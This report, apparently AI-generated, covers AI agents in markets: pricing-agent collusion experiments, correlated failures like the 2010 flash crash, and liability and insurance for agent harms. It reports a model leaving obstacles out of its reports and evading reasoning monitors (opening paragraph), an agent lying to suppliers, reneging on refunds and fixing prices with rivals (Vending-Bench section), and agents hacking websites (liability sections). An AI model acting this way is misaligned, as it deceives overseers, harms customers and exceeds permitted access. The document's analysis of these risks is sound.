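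Any rate based on monitoring includes only what the monitors catch. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Fewer flags could therefore mean that agents are behaving better or that monitors are missing more, and outsiders would need to test the monitors to tell which.

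## What happens in markets run by AI agents

The agents in those incidents did things nobody had permitted. In a market, agents can also cause harm while doing exactly what their owners asked. One example is algorithmic collusion between suppliers' pricing programs. Thousands of agents may also make the same reasonable decision at once, emptying a warehouse or crashing a market.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

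Suppose two suppliers each earn $100 a day when they compete hard and $140 when both charge high prices. If one cuts its price while the other holds, it wins most of the customers and earns $170 that day. But if the rival then cuts its own price and raises it again only slowly, the first supplier might earn $100, $110 and $125 over the next three days before both return to $140. It would have gained $30 on the first day and lost $85 over the next three, so it would have earned more by keeping its price high.

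A program can learn this by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates how much profit will follow, now and later, from charging a certain price after a certain pair of prices in the previous round. After each round, the program updates one entry:

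new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, is the value of next round's profit relative to this round's. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually settles on those with the highest estimates.

Suppose one program cuts its price and the other responds with a cut. The first program then earns less in the next round, so it lowers its estimate of how profitable cutting is. The second program learns that a high price earns almost nothing against a cheaper rival, so it keeps responding to cuts with cuts. Eventually both may learn that a high price earns the most as long as the other program charges one too.

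To measure how far this goes, Calvano and colleagues compare profits with two benchmarks, the profit under competition and the profit if a single monopolist set both prices:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. If the observed profit is 140, the competitive profit 100 and the monopoly profit 150, then Δ is (140 − 100)/(150 − 100), or 0.8.

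In the experiment, two programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. Average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 at every combination of learning settings that Calvano and colleagues tried. The programs punished a price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. When the programs gave future profits much less weight (a δ of 0.35), Δ fell to 0.16, and programs without memory also set prices close to competitive levels. That is good evidence that punishment kept prices high, because punishing a price cut requires remembering it. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial.

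The weakness of this result is how long the programs took to reach it. At the midpoint of the settings, they needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about a year and seven months at one price a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, though. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, conclude that Q-learning can learn collusion only over periods too long to matter to a company. They also object that the experiments commit all competitors to the same algorithm. These are strong reasons not to treat the 2020 result as a forecast for shops that use Q-learning.

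German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Stations don't announce when they start using pricing software, so Assad and colleagues (2024) inferred it from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reports their finding that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, because one program can't keep prices high alone. However, the study doesn't show what the programs had learned, and any errors in the inferred adoption dates would make the comparison less accurate.

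### Language models as price-setters

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice to arrive at high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Its instructions, in plain English, were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer.

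Prices rose above the competitive level anyway, and small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions changed how far. One set of instructions repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, while another said that a lower price usually sells more. Agents given the first set charged higher prices, and their total profits were close to a monopolist's.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war was part of the reason. They went back to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the simulation from there. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes. This is stronger evidence than the agent's explanation of its prices, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer.

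A company may find it hard to prevent collusion by rewording its agents' instructions. Economic theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future will collude less, so Fish and colleagues told the agents that early profits were better than later ones. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the wording that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Average profit works out at about 0.43 on Calvano's measure. GPT-5.2 therefore colluded less than GPT-4 had with the same wording, but two years of progress had not eliminated the collusion.

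### Different programs in one market

Real suppliers will probably use different models, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences break up collusion, mostly with agents built on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical agents that pursue long-run profit | 22% |
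| Two agents, one of which pursues only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one of which sees less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two agents, one built on a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three identical agents | 36% |
| Four identical agents | 11% |
| Five identical agents | 3% |

Most of these differences helped customers, as did having at least four sellers. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also prevented lasting collusion. But a difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

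Lee's results are less reassuring. He put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, Δ was 0.79. It was 0.72 with Google's Gemini and only 0.24 with DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT agents captured none of the extra profit, but only because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. So having four sellers isn't enough to protect customers if the model they use is prone to collude.

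Mixing the models didn't reliably lower prices either. Lee found no significant difference between the mixed markets as a group and the uniform ones, although the market with one seller from each company was less collusive than the average uniform market. Gemini tended to raise prices in mixed markets, while the others undercut it by a few cents and took its customers. A court that looked for the seller that led prices up would therefore find Gemini, which earned the least of the three models that colluded.

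The way a business sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and economists would expect fierce competition. Agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own past profits, and every 25 rounds they chose a range of prices for a program to draw from. When these agents competed with each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

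An official who checked only a pricing agent's instructions and model could therefore miss the cause of high prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors also need to check what information the agent receives and how it sets prices.

All of these experiments are simulations that use a fixed formula in place of customers, so the percentages are poor predictions for any real market. The finding that language models can keep prices high without being told to is much better supported, since several groups have reproduced it with different models. Whether they do so in a given market depends on details that vary between businesses.

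### What competition law can do about it

Competition law targets agreements between rivals, so if suppliers' programs reach a high price just by responding to each other's prices, there may be nobody to prosecute.

Officials have warned companies not to rely on this. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in a May 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was describing what the department expects of companies that claim to take antitrust law seriously, not a rule that makes high prices illegal when nobody agreed to them.

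Ordering agents not to collude is one possible remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested both a written prohibition and an outside system that enforced penalties, in markets where agents chose quantities rather than prices. According to Lee, only the enforcement system reduced collusion.

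Limiting the data that competitors share looks more promising, because a program can't punish a price cut that it can't detect. The Justice Department took this approach in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. But customers also use public prices to compare sellers, so it makes more sense to restrict the private data that competitors pool through a shared supplier than to hide prices from everyone.

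### When the buyers have agents too

Customers' agents could make collusion harder to sustain. They can easily compare many suppliers, so a supplier wins more orders by cutting its price and is more tempted to do so. It can also offer the discount privately, so its rivals don't know to punish it. The drop from 22% to 7% in Keppo and colleagues' experiment when one seller saw less data suggests that such secrecy could weaken collusion a lot.

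This depends on the buyers' agents choosing well. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) uses a simulated market to test whether they do. Some agents act for customers and others for businesses, and they search, ask questions, negotiate and make payments. Because the customers and businesses are invented, the researchers know which deal was best for each customer and can measure how much value the agents lost.

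The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them a good shortlist, but did much worse as the market grew. The models also tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times more valuable to a business than a better offer. If the café's agent behaves like this, a supplier will gain more by answering in a second than by lowering its price.

*Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) on what he calls "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the same biases in customers' agents. Customers pay more even though the platform and the sellers never agreed to collude.

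Buyers' agents would probably increase competition if they compared offers carefully, but the agents in Microsoft's market often didn't. Newer models may do better. In the meantime, a simple rule could help. The café owner could tell her agent to wait an hour and collect at least five quotes before it accepts one.

### Agents that run a shop

Other experiments put one agent in charge of a whole business, handling stock and customers as well as prices. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the AI safety firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The customers were employees, many of whom enjoyed testing the agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the agent lost money and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value.

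The second phase used newer models and better tools, including software for keeping track of customers, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Because the models and tools changed together, the experiment can't show which caused the improvement.

The agents still had trouble with the law. In one exchange, they were willing to sign a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading onion futures. The Decoder lists legal problems and manipulation by customers as the main remaining obstacles. Signing an illegal contract is more worrying than selling tungsten cubes cheaply, because an owner who profits from the contract may not look for the problem.

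Simulated shops let researchers compare models under the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has an agent run a vending machine, which means ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each of these jobs is easy, but early models often got worse at them over long periods. They forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and sometimes never recovered. *AutoVend* (2026) describes two later versions from Andon Labs: Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an Arena in which several agents each run one machine and compete with each other.

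By February 2026, the problem was mainly dishonesty and collusion rather than incompetence. Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished the simulated year with about $8,000 on average, compared with a previous best of about $5,500. Its instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In the Arena, it contacted its competitors and persuaded them to charge the same prices.

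Opus 4.6 showed signs of knowing that the customers were simulated, so it might have behaved better in a real shop. Its instructions also encouraged ruthlessness. But some owners will write similar instructions, and an agent that obeys them will hurt people who had no say in them. Spending caps wouldn't prevent this, because every lie made money for the owner.

The law at least already covers the kind of price-fixing that occurred in the Arena. The agents exchanged messages and agreed on prices, so an investigator with the records could prove an agreement.

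### Thousands of agents with the same model

Many businesses will run agents built on the same few models. In Lee's experiment, each company's model had its own pricing patterns, so businesses that choose the same model get the same patterns, even if their agents never communicate.

Suppose 1,000 cafés use purchasing agents, and each agent has a 1% chance per day of deciding to buy three months' worth of cups. If the agents decide independently, about ten cafés place a large order each day, and almost never more than 25. A wholesaler can easily plan for that. Now suppose all the agents use the same model and react to news in the same way, such as a false report of a paper shortage. On 99 days out of 100 no café places a large order, and on the other day all 1,000 do.

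The average is ten orders a day in both cases, so testing agents one at a time would show no difference. Each agent's decision may be sensible, because a café that expects a shortage should stock up. But the wholesaler runs out of cups, which seems to confirm the false report and leads other buyers to order more. The same thing could happen with bank deposits if the agents managing people's savings all moved them on the same afternoon.

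Using several models should reduce this danger, though by less than one might expect from the number of brands. Two companies' products may run on the same underlying model, and different models may have learned from much of the same text. Businesses also have little reason to pick an unusual model, because the risk created by their choice falls mostly on others.

### The flash crash

Stock markets have already had an accident of this kind. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares dropped within minutes to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the sudden drop within about 20 minutes.

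The two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that September. They traced the crash to a program that an investment company had started at 2:32 pm to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures (75,000 contracts whose value follows the share index). The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it was selling.

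High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Very few buyers wanted to keep what they bought, even though trading volume was high.

At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in these futures for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover. By then many firms had stopped trading individual shares because their systems had detected unusual activity. With so few real offers left, some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

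Some people dispute that the selling program was the main cause. In 2015 American prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud the next year. Either way, the selling program followed its owner's instructions and the firms that withdrew acted prudently, but the combination of their decisions caused the damage.

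### Trading halts and their limits

Regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses in trading. From June 2010, exchanges stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. A later rule, which began to take effect in 2013, prevents trades outside a band around the recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 index can each stop the whole stock market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day.

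The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. But halts can cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, trading in individual shares and funds paused nearly 1,300 times. Traders couldn't work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held weren't trading, so some funds fell much further than their holdings.

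Halts are harder to apply to paper cups. An exchange can stop all trading because every order passes through it, but the cafés' agents buy from hundreds of separate suppliers. A large shopping platform could pause its own sales of a product when orders suddenly multiply, but the agents might then rush to its competitors. Limits on each agent, such as a cap on order size, don't need a central exchange and would slow a rush wherever it started.

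A pause also helps only if something changes before it ends. The pause in 2010 gave firms time to notice that shares had become far too cheap. An agent that gets the same false report after the pause will probably make the same decision again unless a person steps in or better information arrives.

### What financial authorities have concluded

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on a small number of similar models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and urged them to run stress tests designed around AI.

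AI agents have not yet caused a financial crisis, so these warnings rest on reasoning and on precedents like the flash crash. Regulators could improve the evidence cheaply with a stress test, in which they give the agents of twenty banks the same misleading news in a simulated market and see how many sell. This would be more informative than each bank's own tests, because no bank can see how its competitors' agents would respond.

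Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh treat many of these questions as open in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). They ask how agents will interact with people and with each other, how agents will change markets and companies, and what institutions a market of agents needs to work well.

The pricing experiments leave out some of the factors that would determine whether collusion lasts. For example, they fix the number of sellers. In a real market, high prices attract newcomers, and cheap agents could make it easier to start a business. If a new cup supplier could open within a week, collusion among the existing ones might not last. But the newcomer would need a pricing program too, and it might choose the same model as its competitors and end up colluding with them.

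## Whether liability and insurance make companies careful enough

Customers who pay too much because two pricing programs settled on a high price will usually have nobody to sue. Lawsuits are more useful when an AI agent does identifiable damage, and people who favor few constraints rely on them in such cases.

Liability compensates victims, but it should also prevent harm. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If a $10,000 filter would prevent $50,000 of expected damage to other people's computers, buying the filter is cheaper than paying for the damage. The company wouldn't buy a $100,000 filter that did the same job, and society wouldn't want it to. Officials don't have to work out which filters are worth buying, because the company has a reason to do so itself. But it has this incentive only if victims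 can prove their cases and the company can afford to pay them.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose the café chain's purchasing agent guesses the password to a wholesaler's website and damages the ordering system, which costs $30,000 to repair. The wholesaler can't sue the agent, which isn't a legal person, but it could sue the café chain or the agent's developer.

| Kind of liability | What the wholesaler must prove | Likely difficulty |
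|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed it a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused the damage | The developer holds most of the evidence about training and testing |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is uncommon and very dangerous even when people are careful, and it caused the damage | Few judges would put buying cups in this category |
| Product liability | The agent is a product, its design or warnings were defective, and the defect caused the damage | The wholesaler may have to describe a safer design that the developer could have used |

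American courts often judge negligence using a test from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. The harm must also be foreseeable. Hawthorne (2026) notes that leaders of AI companies have said even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that hurt outsiders. A developer whose chief executive has said this will struggle to argue that the harm was not foreseeable.

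The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, who must pay for their neighbours' injuries however careful they were. Strict liability also gives companies a financial reason to do less of a risky activity. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to run fewer dangerous tests.

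Product liability applies to software only if a court treats it as a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida did so in a case against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. According to George Mason University (2026), the court was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so it didn't rule on whether the chatbot was defective. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that AI systems can change after release and that many companies may contribute to one system, which makes it harder to say whose design failed.

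Courts also usually don't allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial losses, so a supplier whose staff waste a morning on an agent's pointless enquiries would probably get nothing. Contract law may not help the agent's user either. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. Under a law in force in nearly every American state, the user may have to honour the booking even though no person reviewed it.

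### What courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on who must pay for an AI agent's unauthorised action. The closest case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that shops for its users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store, and sued in November 2025 under federal and California laws against computer intrusion.

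In March a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order never took effect, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the agent worked through the browser on the user's own computer, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court therefore found that the user had accessed Amazon's site with the help of "a tool, not a person". It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law.

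The agent was doing what its user wanted, so the case is little help in judging what would happen if an agent disobeyed. The ruling could also leave users worse off. If the person who gives the order is the one who accesses the website, the café owner is the obvious person for the wholesaler to sue, although computer crime laws generally apply only if she acted knowingly or intentionally.

The lawsuit over Hugging Face is a more direct test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies partly on a California law, in force since January, that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it can't point to a user as Perplexity did.

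LASST's case still has two problems. The state's computer crime law covers a company that "knowingly" accesses a system without permission, and losing one defence doesn't establish what OpenAI knew. LASST also wasn't the victim of the breach. It says it was harmed by having to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Hugging Face, which worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach, isn't part of the lawsuit. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

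Other plaintiffs want to prevent future harm. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that this request was still pending in November, and that eight more states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's attorney general also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a California court to freeze the development of more capable models at five companies.

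A judge who granted such a freeze would be making a decision much like those in the frontier-model bills, but without a specialist staff or a statute setting out when to lift it. Advocates of few constraints have in mind payment for damage already done, so these cases aren't good examples of their approach.

### Bills that would make it easier to sue

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap about intent. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would apply the federal computer crime law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would also face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

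The bill's standard for developers is close to negligence, with the added threat of prison. After July, no leading developer could plausibly claim it had no reason to know. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that sends the police a false murder tip.

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Crowell & Moring describe the CLAIM Act and a second bill as creating grounds to sue developers and operators over hacking.

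Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act is broader because it would create federal product liability for AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a business using an AI system could ask a court to dismiss it from a lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent. This would protect the café chain if a solvent developer built its agent, but the wholesaler could still sue the chain if the developer had gone bankrupt. The RISE Act (text on Congress.wiki) would do roughly the opposite by shielding some developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals use their AI.

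### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order the developer to disclose what it knows, and presumes a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal link to the harm, the court can presume either one once the victim shows that it is likely. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.

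These rules are much less useful for businesses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive excludes property used only for work, as well as data used for work. If an agent wiped a freelancer's hard drive, she could claim for her family photographs but not for her clients' files, and the wholesaler with the broken ordering system could claim nothing.

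A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these other claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence easier to prove. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of its duties caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by agents therefore depend mostly on the laws of the 27 member countries.

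### When the harm is bigger than the company

Even a victim who wins in court can't collect more than the defendant has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this limit affects safety. A judgment-proof company is one that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, and it ignores the part it couldn't pay for when it decides how careful to be.

Suppose a $40 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $20 million, so the precaution would save society $80 million, twice what it costs. But a firm worth $2 billion can't lose more than $2 billion. Its expected loss would fall only from $20 million to $4 million. The firm wouldn't take the precaution, because it would spend $40 million to save $16 million.

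Under strict liability, a firm would need to be worth at least $5 billion before the precaution paid for itself ($40 million divided by 0.8%). A negligence rule works slightly better if courts regard the precaution as part of reasonable care, because a firm that took it would owe nothing even after a disaster. The precaution would then save this firm its whole expected loss of $20 million. That is still less than the $40 million cost, but the threshold falls to $4 billion.

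Google could pay $10 billion, so for damage of that size the problem is worst among smaller companies, including those that build agents on other companies' models. Contracts can make it worse. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The wholesaler can still sue the provider, because it never signed that contract. But the bill may still end up with the café chain, which couldn't have changed the model and may not be able to pay.

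### Weil's two remedies

Weil would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) says his framework would require more insurance as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increase.

If the firm worth $2 billion had to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it, ignoring the insurer's costs. The firm would spend $40 million on the precaution to save $80 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm took the precaution. If every firm paid the same premium, the precaution would save the firm nothing, and it would have even less reason to be careful than an uninsured firm, which risks its own $2 billion.

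Insurance also can't cover a disaster that would bankrupt the insurers. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the nonprofits' lawsuit cites Anthropic's 10 November filing to the American securities regulator. Anthropic said in the filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have reason to emphasize risks in such filings, since investors can sue them for leaving risks out, but no insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed millions.

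In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals such a risk, so that companies pay for it before a catastrophe happens.

In the example, an uninsured firm could pay $2 billion of the $10 billion, which leaves $8 billion unpaid. At a 1% chance, the unpaid part has an expected cost of $80 million. Assume that the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident that does $50 million of damage, and that the precaution cuts this chance to 2%. The court should then set punitive damages for the small accident at

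$80 million / 10% = $800 million

The firm would expect to pay $80 million in punitive damages without the precaution and $16 million with it. With its own expected loss from the disaster, the totals are $100 million and $20 million, the same as the expected harm to society. The firm now takes the precaution, even though it could not pay for the harm a disaster would cause.

American law would have to change for this to happen. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, says that current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and this one is sixteen times that compensation.

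The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and one expert witness could easily say 0.1% and another 5%. The right award would be $80 million at 0.1%, but at 5% it would be $4 billion, twice what the firm is worth.

Weil also acknowledges that companies might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a developer could block its agents from well-known websites, which would avoid embarrassing break-ins but leave the agents just as likely to attack other sites. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. This restriction is sensible, but courts would have to answer another hard technical question to apply it. There may also be no small accident to punish if Bengio is right that a capable agent might hide what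 it is doing.

### What insurers cover and charge

Many ordinary policies don't mention AI, so they may cover damage caused by an AI agent even if the insurer never planned for it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general business cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drawn up a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

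Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such policies suit a café chain whose agent starts ordering the wrong cups. They also give insurers a reason to test agents before covering them.

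Developers have been able to get far less insurance than they would need to cover the harms they worry about. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That would pay for at most 3% of the $10 billion disaster.

Insurers publish few prices for AI cover, and a high price wouldn't necessarily mean that agents are dangerous, because it could reflect the risk of many customers claiming at once. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays $10 million a year on average and almost never more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year out of 100.

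Each customer's agent is equally risky in both cases, and the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has to keep much more money in reserve in the second. If holding reserves costs 8% a year, a fair premium is about $11,600 per customer in the first case and $90,000 in the second.

Changes in the law affect prices too. Ryan, Vance and Boley (2025), in *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability, Raise Insurance Risks*, warn insurers that new state laws let more people sue over AI, so a premium might rise even though agents were behaving better. The limits on cover are more informative than the price, because they suggest that insurers fear one enormous loss more than many small ones. Insurers would need incident rates to price the small losses well, and AI companies haven't published them.

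### Lawsuits or approval in advance

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that AI developers impose risks on other people. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly.

Liability has advantages over approval in advance. A developer knows its models better than an official does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. The developer can release a harmless product without waiting for permission and replace an outdated safeguard without asking anyone to rewrite a rule. Liability also covers damage caused by models a developer uses only internally, which some of the proposed laws leave out.

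But victims often can't tell who harmed them. In May 2026 someone attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of malicious packages. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI says it is investigating. A less conspicuous attack might never have led to a suspect.

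Other victims lose too little to sue. A café would not hire a lawyer to recover the $500 it lost to the fraudster with the fake cup invoices. Victims may also have reasons to cooperate with the company that harmed them, as Hugging Face did. If only one harm in ten leads to payment, the $50,000 of expected damage in the first example costs the company $5,000, so the company no longer buys the $10,000 filter.

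Some regulation would make liability work better. Compulsory logs and prompt disclosure would help victims identify the responsible company, and compulsory insurance would help them collect damages. None of these requires an official to approve a model. But when a harm would be too large for anyone to pay for, the company already stands to lose everything, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little and prevention is the only remaining option.

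Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Nine months after Amazon sued Perplexity, the appeals court sent the case back to the district court. At the pace METR estimated in January, the length of tasks agents can complete would have roughly quadrupled over those nine months.

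## Whether people keep their influence when AI does most of the work

Lawsuits and insurance deal with damage that somebody caused. But people could lose most of their say over the economy and the state even if every AI system obeyed its owner and every company obeyed the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary AI progress creates a substantial risk of this loss, and that it could be permanent.

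### How people could lose influence without anyone doing wrong

Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott. Kulveit and colleagues think a bigger reason is that these systems have always needed people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies make money mainly by employing people and selling them what they want. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, which has given rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Ideas and customs depend on people to spread them, so a culture that ruined its members tended to disappear with them.

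AI that could do all this work would remove the need for people, and competition would push companies to use it. A café chain that keeps a human buyer while its rivals use AI agents pays more for the same cups. A bank whose staff read every loan application loses customers to one whose AI answers in a second. Each business that delegates to AI is making a sensible decision, and those that refuse may not survive. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

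Kulveit and colleagues describe two more pressures. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but they face few such costs when they use AI. And people who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to choose from.

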